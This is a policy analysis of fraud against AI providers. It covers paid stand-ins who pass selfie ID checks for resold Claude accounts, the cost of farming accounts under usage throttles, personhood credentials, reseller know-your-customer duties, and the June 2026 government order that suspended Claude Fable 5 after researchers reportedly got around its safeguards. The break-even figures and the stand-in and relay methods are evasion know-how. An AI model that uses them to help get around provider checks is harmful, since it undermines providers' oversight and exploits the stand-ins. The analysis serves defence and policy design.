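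Persona's own statistics show that attempted fraud is common. The company rejected more than 27 million selfies as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across customers in many industries, according to an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake image or another imitation of a face, made up 86.2 percent of these cases, and 76.5 percent of the attempts involved no AI-generated image. The figures come from a company that sells software to detect such fraud. They also exclude every fraud that succeeded and may include honest people whom the software misjudged, so nobody can use them to calculate the software's error rate.

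### Forged documents and stand-ins

Members of Chinese-language forums discuss services that generate fake identity documents with AI. According to SecurityLab, they criticise the quality of the images and warn that the sites may be collecting customers' photos. Qian, however, reports that AI services have produced fake IDs and digital doubles that can pass checks on major platforms. Both accounts could be right if quality varies, but neither includes a success rate against the checks that AI providers use.

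A *stand-in* is a real person paid to pass an identity check for an account that others will use. Better software doesn't stop stand-ins, because their documents are genuine, their faces match and they are live on camera. The software correctly identifies the stand-in, but other people use the account afterwards.

Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for such checks. More specific reports came from Indonesia and Russia in November 2026.

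In a viral post on the Chinese network RedNote, a user claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass identity checks for Claude accounts that he would resell. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described the post, but SecurityLab found no independent confirmation that any such deal was completed.

Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an Indonesian blog post, traces a similar claim to X on November 8. The claim appeared beside an older story about a share-trading app that gave new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah. People allegedly registered poor villagers, sold the shares and gave the villagers rice instead of the money. The blog post says that the posts on X don't prove that a single operation exists, and that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed them.

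The evidence of a market is somewhat better. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340 at seven yuan to the dollar). The price depended on the subscription plan, so part of it may have been for the plan rather than the verified identity. The sellers offered no guarantee against Anthropic later closing the accounts. The advertisements don't show how many of the accounts were real or how many people bought them.

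In Russia, intermediaries offer to get a customer's account through the check for 4,000 to 5,000 roubles ($50 to $63 at an illustrative 80 roubles to the dollar), according to *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (Antipov, 2026). They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan at building sites and other workplaces and share the fee with them. The Russian news site Life.ru credits the report to Baza, a Telegram channel, so the two articles are probably not independent evidence. Nobody has reported how many customers have used the service or how much the workers receive.

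Passing the check may not help these customers for long. Anthropic serves the three countries that issued the documents but not Russia. As Antipov points out, its rules depend on where the user is, regardless of their passport. Anthropic also forbids customers from sharing their accounts. A provider that sees a Tajik passport and a Russian internet address still has grounds to close the account.

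Stand-ins would be more expensive to use if the provider asked for another selfie when an account's use suddenly rose or a throttle began. An intermediary can pay a building worker once and never see him again, but a repeat check would require finding the same worker. Honest customers would spend a few more minutes on the check and might be wrongly rejected.

### When a false account pays for itself

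Whether the added cost matters depends on what a farmer can earn from an account before the provider closes it:

earnings = monthly resale value × share of the limit left after the cut × life of the account in months

Suppose an account's full allowance resells for $100 a month, the throttle cuts the limit to a tenth, and the account lasts half a month. It then earns $100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $5. These inputs are illustrative, as nobody has measured them together. With them, the total cost of obtaining an account, including any fee to the provider, determines whether farming pays:

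| Cost of the account | Profit without a throttle | Profit under the throttle | Resale price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $48 | $3 | 0.4 times the old price |
| $30 | $20 | –$25 | 6 times |
| $50 | $0 | –$45 | 10 times |

A farmer who pays $2 for an account can keep operating during the emergency without raising prices. One who pays $30 makes money in normal times but has to charge six times as much under the throttle.

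Customers might accept that. Many relays charge about a tenth of the official price, so a sixfold rise would bring them to 60 percent of it, and a tenfold rise would match it. A $50 account would therefore remove the relay's discount, but customers with urgent work could still have reason to pay.

How long an account lasts matters as much as what it costs. If passing the check made a provider less suspicious, so that the account lasted three months instead of half a month, it would earn $30 under the same throttle, enough to cover a $30 stand-in at the old price. If the provider instead closed the account within two hours, it would earn less than three cents, assuming its use was spread evenly over the month, and that wouldn't cover even a phone code. A verified account therefore needs as much monitoring as any other.

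Checking only flagged accounts adds less to a farmer's costs than checking every account. If the provider flags an account that cost $2, the farmer won't pay a stand-in $30 to pass the check, because a new account is cheaper. The request for a document therefore works as a ban, and its effect depends on how quickly the provider's detectors flag the replacement. Only a check that every new account must pass, either at signup or before it gets a useful allowance, adds the price of a stand-in to the cost of each account.

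In the earlier example, where 1 million accounts were cut to a tenth of their limits, pools with 2 percent of normal use needed 180,000 new accounts to recover completely. US phone codes for those accounts would cost about $47,000. Stand-ins at $50 each would cost $9 million, and the operators would have to find 180,000 willing people, or fewer if the provider let each person verify more than one account.

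The determined user who needs nine extra accounts would pay $450 for stand-ins, instead of $2.34 for phone codes. A criminal group could still afford that, but each of the nine people recruited is a possible witness.

### Privacy, exclusion and wrongful bans

If face data leaks, customers can't change their faces the way they would change a password. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that facial geometry templates may count as biometric data under some US states' privacy laws. Constantin also reports that the chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after its users objected. When OpenAI introduced its check, a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, on the company's forum, that a verification partner could go bankrupt or be hacked and leave customers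 with little recourse.

Anthropic replies that it doesn't train models on identity data or share it for marketing, and that Persona must encrypt the data and delete it on a schedule Anthropic sets. But Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and Anthropic will hand it over if the law requires. These promises reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the images are still stored where a thief or a court could get them. They are least reassuring to people who could be in serious danger if identified, such as a dissident who asks a chatbot about politics.

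Other honest users can't pass the check. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identification, and Anthropic's refusal of digital and temporary documents also excludes some people who have it. A small mistake can have lasting effects. On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge reports that after they submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, OpenAI rejected the identity and would not let the organization try again. Managing several organizations isn't suspicious, but a person who does so may have to wait 90 days after verifying one before verifying the next.

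Customers have also reported losing accounts immediately after passing a check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a valid four-year visa. Anthropic suspended this customer's account as soon as they submitted a Russian passport, two days after collecting the subscription payment. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. Anthropic's rules don't exclude Russian citizens who live in supported countries, and there is no verified evidence that nationality alone caused the suspensions. Antipov cites industry experts who say that Anthropic checks users of other nationalities too.

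If nationality did play a part, the check was poorly suited to enforcing a rule about location. A passport is good evidence of citizenship but poor evidence of residence, so relying on it would block emigrants and let through a stand-in in Moscow who holds a foreign passport. A visa, a local bill or a long history of local logins would be better evidence, but examining these takes more of the provider's time and reveals more about the customer.

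Stand-ins may suffer the most. Qian warns that a face collected to pass one company's check can later help someone open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes. The stand-in then bears the legal consequences. Someone who sat in front of a camera for a few minutes in exchange for cash or rice may not have understood what the account was for. A stricter check makes each stand-in more valuable, so it can increase this harm even as it reduces false accounts.

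The usual defence of identity checks, that the alternatives are worse, is a good argument for checking customers who are in dispute with the provider or want an exemption. A flagged customer would rather show a passport than lose an account, and a hospital can keep its service during a throttle only if the provider can recognise it. The argument is weaker for collecting documents from everyone, because a provider applying a throttle needs to know how many allowances each person has but often doesn't need their name.

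### Proving uniqueness without a name

*Personhood credentials* are digital proofs that their holder is a real person who has received only one such credential from its issuer. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper named after the credentials. The issuer, which might be a government or a private organisation, checks each applicant once and refuses anyone who already has one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to an AI provider that the credential is valid without showing a name, a document or the credential itself.

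One way to build this gives each person a secret number, *x*, which stays on their phone. When the person opens an account with a service *v*, the phone computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = F(*x*, *v*)

F always gives the same result for the same two inputs, but no one can work out *x* from the result. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the provider that *x* belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one. If the person tries to open a second account with the same service, the phone has to produce the same pseudonym, and the provider refuses the account. Another service uses a different *v* and so receives a different pseudonym, which means the two companies can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a customer.

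Bans would also last longer, because a person whose pseudonym is banned can't get a new one by buying another phone number. That makes a wrongful ban more serious, so such a system needs a working appeals process even more than the present one does.

This privacy would weaken a throttle, because someone with accounts at four providers would have four unrelated pseudonyms and four allowances, and the providers couldn't add them up. The providers could agree to use a single value of *v* for an emergency allowance, so that everyone had one pseudonym for all of them. That would let them add up each person's allowances, but it would also let them link that person's accounts while the shared pseudonym was in use.

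The number of issuers matters for the same reason. If a provider accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, one person can collect five, so k, the number of accounts per person in the earlier formula, could rise to 5. With limits cut to a tenth and 10 percent of normal use in pools, at most 4.4 percent of the cut would leak, compared with 10 percent if pooled users could open unlimited accounts. Accepting only one issuer would reduce the leak further but would give that issuer the power to decide who may use AI.

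Credentials don't solve the problem of stand-ins, because a person can rent out a credential as easily as they can pass a passport check for someone else. The closest precedent is Worldcoin, now called World, which scans people's irises so that each person can register only once. Qian reports that a black market sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. In the break-even example, that price would make farming unprofitable during a throttle unless resale prices rose about sixfold, but it would not stop farming in normal times.

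An issuer can discourage renting by making credentials expire or asking for a new scan from time to time. A person who might want the account later also has a reason not to lend out their only credential. Intermediaries appear to look for people who lack this reason because they never expect to use Claude.

Before AI providers could rely on personhood credentials in an emergency, issuers would have to enrol most of the providers' customers, including people without passports. Issuers would also need a way to replace lost credentials without giving anyone two. Firms would need a separate arrangement, because a business account may serve thousands of people who have no direct contact with the provider.

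## Who must know the customer when access is resold

A provider can use document checks to identify the person or firm that holds an account. But clouds, aggregators and relays hold accounts for other people to use, so a provider can verify every account holder and still not know who is sending the requests. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to apply a restriction that depended on knowing who was sending them.

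### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but it did not do so.

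The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that in the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives, so relays may have helped bring about the order.

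Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening and asked Amazon Web Services to do the same "for all users in all regions", according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives the time of the notice as 9:26 p.m. Eastern, about four hours after the order.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its June 12 statement had said only that this was necessary to ensure compliance. Nobody outside the company has tested the explanation, but it fits the customer information Anthropic was collecting. An email address, phone number or payment card doesn't establish nationality, and only some consumer customers had shown an identity document.

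Anthropic could not have determined from passports alone which customers it could serve without a licence. The export rules don't count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have had to distinguish a French citizen with a green card from one on a tourist visa. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so an American using Fable 5 in Paris would apparently have needed a licence too. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports speculation that Anthropic could use its new checks to readmit people who proved their US citizenship. That might have worked for individual subscribers, given time, but a business account can have thousands of users who never deal with Anthropic.

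Two weeks into the order, on June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic now only had to recognise organisations it already knew, rather than establish anyone's nationality, and each organisation controlled which employees used its account. This was practical for Mythos 5, which had few customers, but Fable 5 was open to hundreds of millions of people and stayed off until Commerce ended the order on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

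A provider can therefore withdraw a model from everyone within hours without knowing who its users are, but it can restrict the model for only some of them if it already has the facts that distinguish them from the rest. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needs proportionate remedies between those two extremes. An emergency throttle with exemptions would be one such remedy, and providers would need the facts that identify exempt users before the emergency.

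### Why checking the direct customer is not enough

After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to look beyond their employees' own logins. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it explains that a foreign employee's prompt can also reach a restricted model through a sales platform, a coding tool or an autonomous agent that calls the model in the background. The firm advised them to check whether any of their suppliers were still sending requests to the models through other platforms.

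A throttle would have the same blind spot. Suppose an aggregator's 1,000 customers each use 100 units a day through its single account with a provider. The provider cuts that account from 100,000 units a day to 10,000. Total use falls by 90 percent, as intended, but the aggregator decides how to divide what remains. It could give each customer 10 units, or it could sell full service to the 100 customers who pay most and nothing to the other 900. In the second case, a hospital could be cut off while the group the throttle was meant to slow keeps full service.

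A limit on a reseller's account works like a small total cap. It controls how much the reseller's customers use together, but not how much each of them gets.

With a relay, the provider can't do even that, because it doesn't know that the relay is a reseller.

### How banks deal with other banks' clients

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. According to Wood, of the trade-compliance company Descartes, know-your-customer rules require a bank to collect a client's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The bank must also understand the client's activity and where the money comes from, and examine risky clients more closely. But banks also hold accounts for other banks. A Kenyan bank without an American branch may keep a dollar account in New York and use it to make payments for its own clients, whom the New York bank has never met.

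The New York bank generally doesn't have to identify all those clients. It has to investigate the Kenyan bank, including its owners, regulator and controls against money laundering. US law also generally forbids American banks from holding accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country.

The standard is stricter if the Kenyan bank's clients can use the New York account directly. Under the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, the New York bank must then satisfy itself that the Kenyan bank has checked those clients and can supply information about them on request. An aggregator's account is similar because its customers' prompts pass straight through to the provider's model.

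When a client sends $3,000 or more, US rules also require the bank to pass the sender's name, address and account number to the next bank in the chain. The AI equivalent would be an identifier attached to each request, though it would not need to contain a name.

The comparison with banks works for clouds and aggregators, which are known companies with contracts to lose, but much less well for relays. A bank needs a licence, which a regulator can take away, whereas most of the operators in *Real Money, Fake Models* disclosed no verifiable identity. These operators would not declare themselves just because they had a duty to know their customers. The duty could only make undeclared resale a clearer reason to close their accounts.

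Banking rules have also led some large banks to close the accounts of small foreign banks, because they decided that checking them cost more than the business was worth. This left people in poorer countries with fewer ways to send and receive money. An AI provider held responsible for its resellers' customers could likewise drop small aggregators, or stop selling through resellers in whole regions.

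### What a provider could require of resellers

Resellers could verify their own customers and keep the records, which is the arrangement closest to banking. In an emergency, a cloud company could then tell the provider which accounts belonged to hospitals without handing over its whole customer list. Amazon's cloud business already asks new Claude users for some of this information but doesn't review it before granting access. Resellers also earn money from every customer they accept, which gives them a reason to check less carefully.

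A provider could instead ask resellers to attach a stable pseudonymous identifier to each request, as OpenRouter does for providers that require one. The reseller can compute it from the customer's account number and a secret key:

identifier = H(secret key, customer number)

H is a hash function, which is impractical to reverse. Customer numbers are easy to guess, so without the secret key, anyone could run every possible number through H and find the matching customer. The provider adds up the tokens under each identifier and applies the limit to that total. In the earlier example, each of the aggregator's 1,000 customers would get 10 units a day, and the 100 richest could not buy up the others' shares.

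But a dishonest reseller can invent identifiers. If it reports 10,000 identifiers for its 1,000 customers, its allowance rises from 10,000 units a day back to 100,000. This is the N × L problem again, but now the reseller controls N. The provider can contain it by also capping the reseller's total at 10,000 units a day. Invented identifiers would then let the reseller favour some customers over others, but would not increase total use.

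The provider also can't determine from an identifier whether its owner is a hospital or a foreign national, so the reseller would have to verify this and pass it on. Nor can the provider see that the same person also buys from another reseller, which uses a different key. The identifier also reduces privacy, since the provider can collect one person's prompts into a long history even without a name. Resellers could limit this by changing their keys every month and keeping them fixed only during an emergency.

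Audits would give resellers a reason to be honest. An auditor could pick identifiers at random and ask the reseller to produce the verified customer behind each. If 5 percent were invented, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95 percent of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Auditing a reseller to catch invented customers works only if the auditor can recognise them, which is harder if the reseller has forged the records or paid people to pose as customers. Audits also take time, so they would have to happen before an emergency.

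Finally, the provider's contract could require resellers to apply a throttle to their own users. Amazon's cloud carried out a withdrawal within hours in June, so at least one large reseller can act quickly when the instruction is simple. A throttle is more complicated because the reseller would have to lower each customer's limit, protect exempt customers and pass the order on to firms whose apps have their own users. The provider could see whether total usage had fallen, but not whether the reseller had divided the remaining usage among customers as instructed.

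A total cap on each known reseller is the easiest of these measures to apply at short notice, because the provider needs no information about the reseller's customers. The other measures take preparation, but they let a provider slow particular users without slowing the rest.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The June order rested on export law, which the government might also be able to use to make providers and resellers check who their users are. That depends on whether answering a prompt from a person abroad, or from a foreigner in the United States, counts as an export by the provider, which is disputed.

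Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific buyers, but had never sent one this broad. Anthropic had to apply the order to everyone who might type a prompt, whereas a chip company ships goods to a known buyer. The letter also needed less review than a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that it did not require sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

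Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, not its parameters or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

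Commerce's likely reply, according to the essay, is that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't be enough to make access a release.

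Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but agrees it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. He suggests that some of a model's answers could instead count as technology, which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. But it would cover only dangerous answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter named the models and not any particular answers.

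Sanctions law may reach further in one respect, since US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. On June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the order, the company Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit against it.

Congress could settle part of the dispute. On January 12, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of restricted items as well as their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill is mainly about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through foreign or American clouds. But the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access broadly enough to include a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet, so it could apply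 to a model if Commerce made that model a controlled item. The definition includes access on a "negligent basis", which would give cloud companies a strong reason to check their customers.

A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new bill was still pending in the Senate in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

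### Duties to identify customers

The United States came closest to a know-your-customer duty for clouds in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing infrastructure verify their foreign customers. American cloud companies would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compare the duties to those of the financial industry and note that the proposal's broad definition of infrastructure included proxy services, which forward internet traffic for others.

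Commerce stopped taking comments on April 29, 2024, and has not finished the rule. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, still described it as a proposal in 2026 and said companies would have a year to comply once it became final. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on foreign cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but in March 2026 he extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), so the part about identifying customers still has a legal basis. But the rule covers rented infrastructure, and it is unclear whether selling answers from a model would count.

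The White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 imposed no such duty. In it, the White House promised to share information with AI companies, develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, published by IAPS, which also published *Deployment Corrections*, criticises the memorandum for not saying which legal powers the government would use or how it would enforce them.

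A House bill from the same month, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, deals with resellers directly. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to people or companies in countries such as China and Russia, when the model's owner bars those customers because of their location. The definition covers relays that serve ordinary programmers as well as those that serve AI laboratories. The government would have 180 days to identify the providers, and the president could freeze their American assets. Providers that had facilitated distillation could also go on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0.

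As introduced, the bill would do little to support an emergency throttle. It doesn't require anyone to identify customers. It concerns location restrictions, so it would not apply to a reseller who helped customers in Germany get around a per-account limit. It also covers only foreign resellers, and its sanctions apply mainly to those based in or controlled from a country of concern, so an independent operator in a third country could avoid the sanctions.

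Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the bill's definition of distillation relies on companies' terms of service, which differ between providers and often forbid harmless conduct. A throttle enforced through those terms would have a similar problem, because each provider could define resale differently.

The EU's AI Act regulates developers and firms that build or use AI systems, but it has no general requirement to identify a model's customers. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the Commission asked for a restriction that covered only some users, the developer would face the problem Anthropic had in June. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires larger online marketplaces to collect the names, addresses and identification of traders who sell to consumers. These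 records could help trace someone who sells AI accounts on a marketplace, but not the buyers or sellers who use their own websites.

Chinese law requires many online services to register users under their real names. This could give Chinese authorities, but not an American provider, a record of who uses a relay. An unregistered relay may not keep proper records, though. Qian notes that larger unregistered businesses run a greater risk of punishment, which gives operators a reason to stay small.

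### Whether enforcement can reach the resellers

Most resellers that matter for a throttle already break a provider's rules, so new duties would add little unless someone enforced them. Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao argue that the US government has the tools to act against the resellers. Qian argues that each new control has created a new business in evading it. Phone checks created business for people who sell verification codes, and selfie checks created business for people who recruit stand-ins. She compares this to China's internet censorship, which made selling VPNs a thriving business.

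US authorities can act against some of the resale trade. The cluster of 304 relays that Team Cymru measured ran on rented servers in the United States, where a court can order a hosting company to preserve records or cut off a customer. Many relays accept stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze funds. Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys led it to name people in four countries. A company as large as Alibaba has foreign business to lose, so the threat of sanctions might deter it from buying through relays even if the relays ignored the threat.

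However, the government has made little use of its tools. As of July 2026, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. Commerce's export-control bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, which suggests it thought its resources were too small.

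The Entity List may also be the wrong tool. It restricts exports, so if answering a prompt isn't an export, listing a relay would not by itself stop an American company from selling it access to a model. Even if it did, Anthropic already refuses to serve such relays but has trouble recognising their accounts. A listing would help with that only if the government also shared names, addresses or payment details.

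Small operators are harder to reach. Punishing one in Beijing would require cooperation from Chinese authorities, who have shown little interest in keeping developers away from American models. The House bill would allow 210 days for an Entity List decision, while Qian reports that a new relay can be running within hours of a ban. Just Security calls proxy accounts central to the distillation campaigns and stresses diplomacy, which could at least help with operators and servers in allied countries. Uren (2026) is more pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

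Others doubt export controls in general. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't use them to stop the spread of frontier AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who points to the failure of American limits on encryption software in the 1990s. That comparison fits open-weight models, which anyone can copy, better than it fits Claude. Anthropic's models run on servers that the company or its cloud partners control. In June, no reseller could restore access to Fable 5, because there was no longer any account to resell.

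The main weakness in Qian's position is that her examples show people getting around each barrier, but not how many do so or how much they use afterwards. A control can lead people to sell ways around it and still reduce total use by making false accounts more expensive. However, relays were charging about a tenth of official prices even after Anthropic had introduced phone checks, regional restrictions and selfies, so those barriers had not yet made access expensive.

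On this evidence, the Lawfare article is more convincing about large buyers and American servers, and Qian is more convincing about small operators abroad. Neither side can show how much resale falls when the government acts. A provider could measure this by comparing the total tokens charged to accounts behind known relay addresses before and after an enforcement action, and checking whether similar traffic reappeared elsewhere. No provider has published such a comparison.

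For a throttle, timing matters more than which side is right in the long run. An emergency may last days or weeks, but investigations, lawsuits and sanctions take months. Enforcement can therefore help only if it has already reduced the number of pools and of suppliers who can refill them. During the throttle, the provider has to rely on what it and its legitimate resellers can do with the information they already hold.
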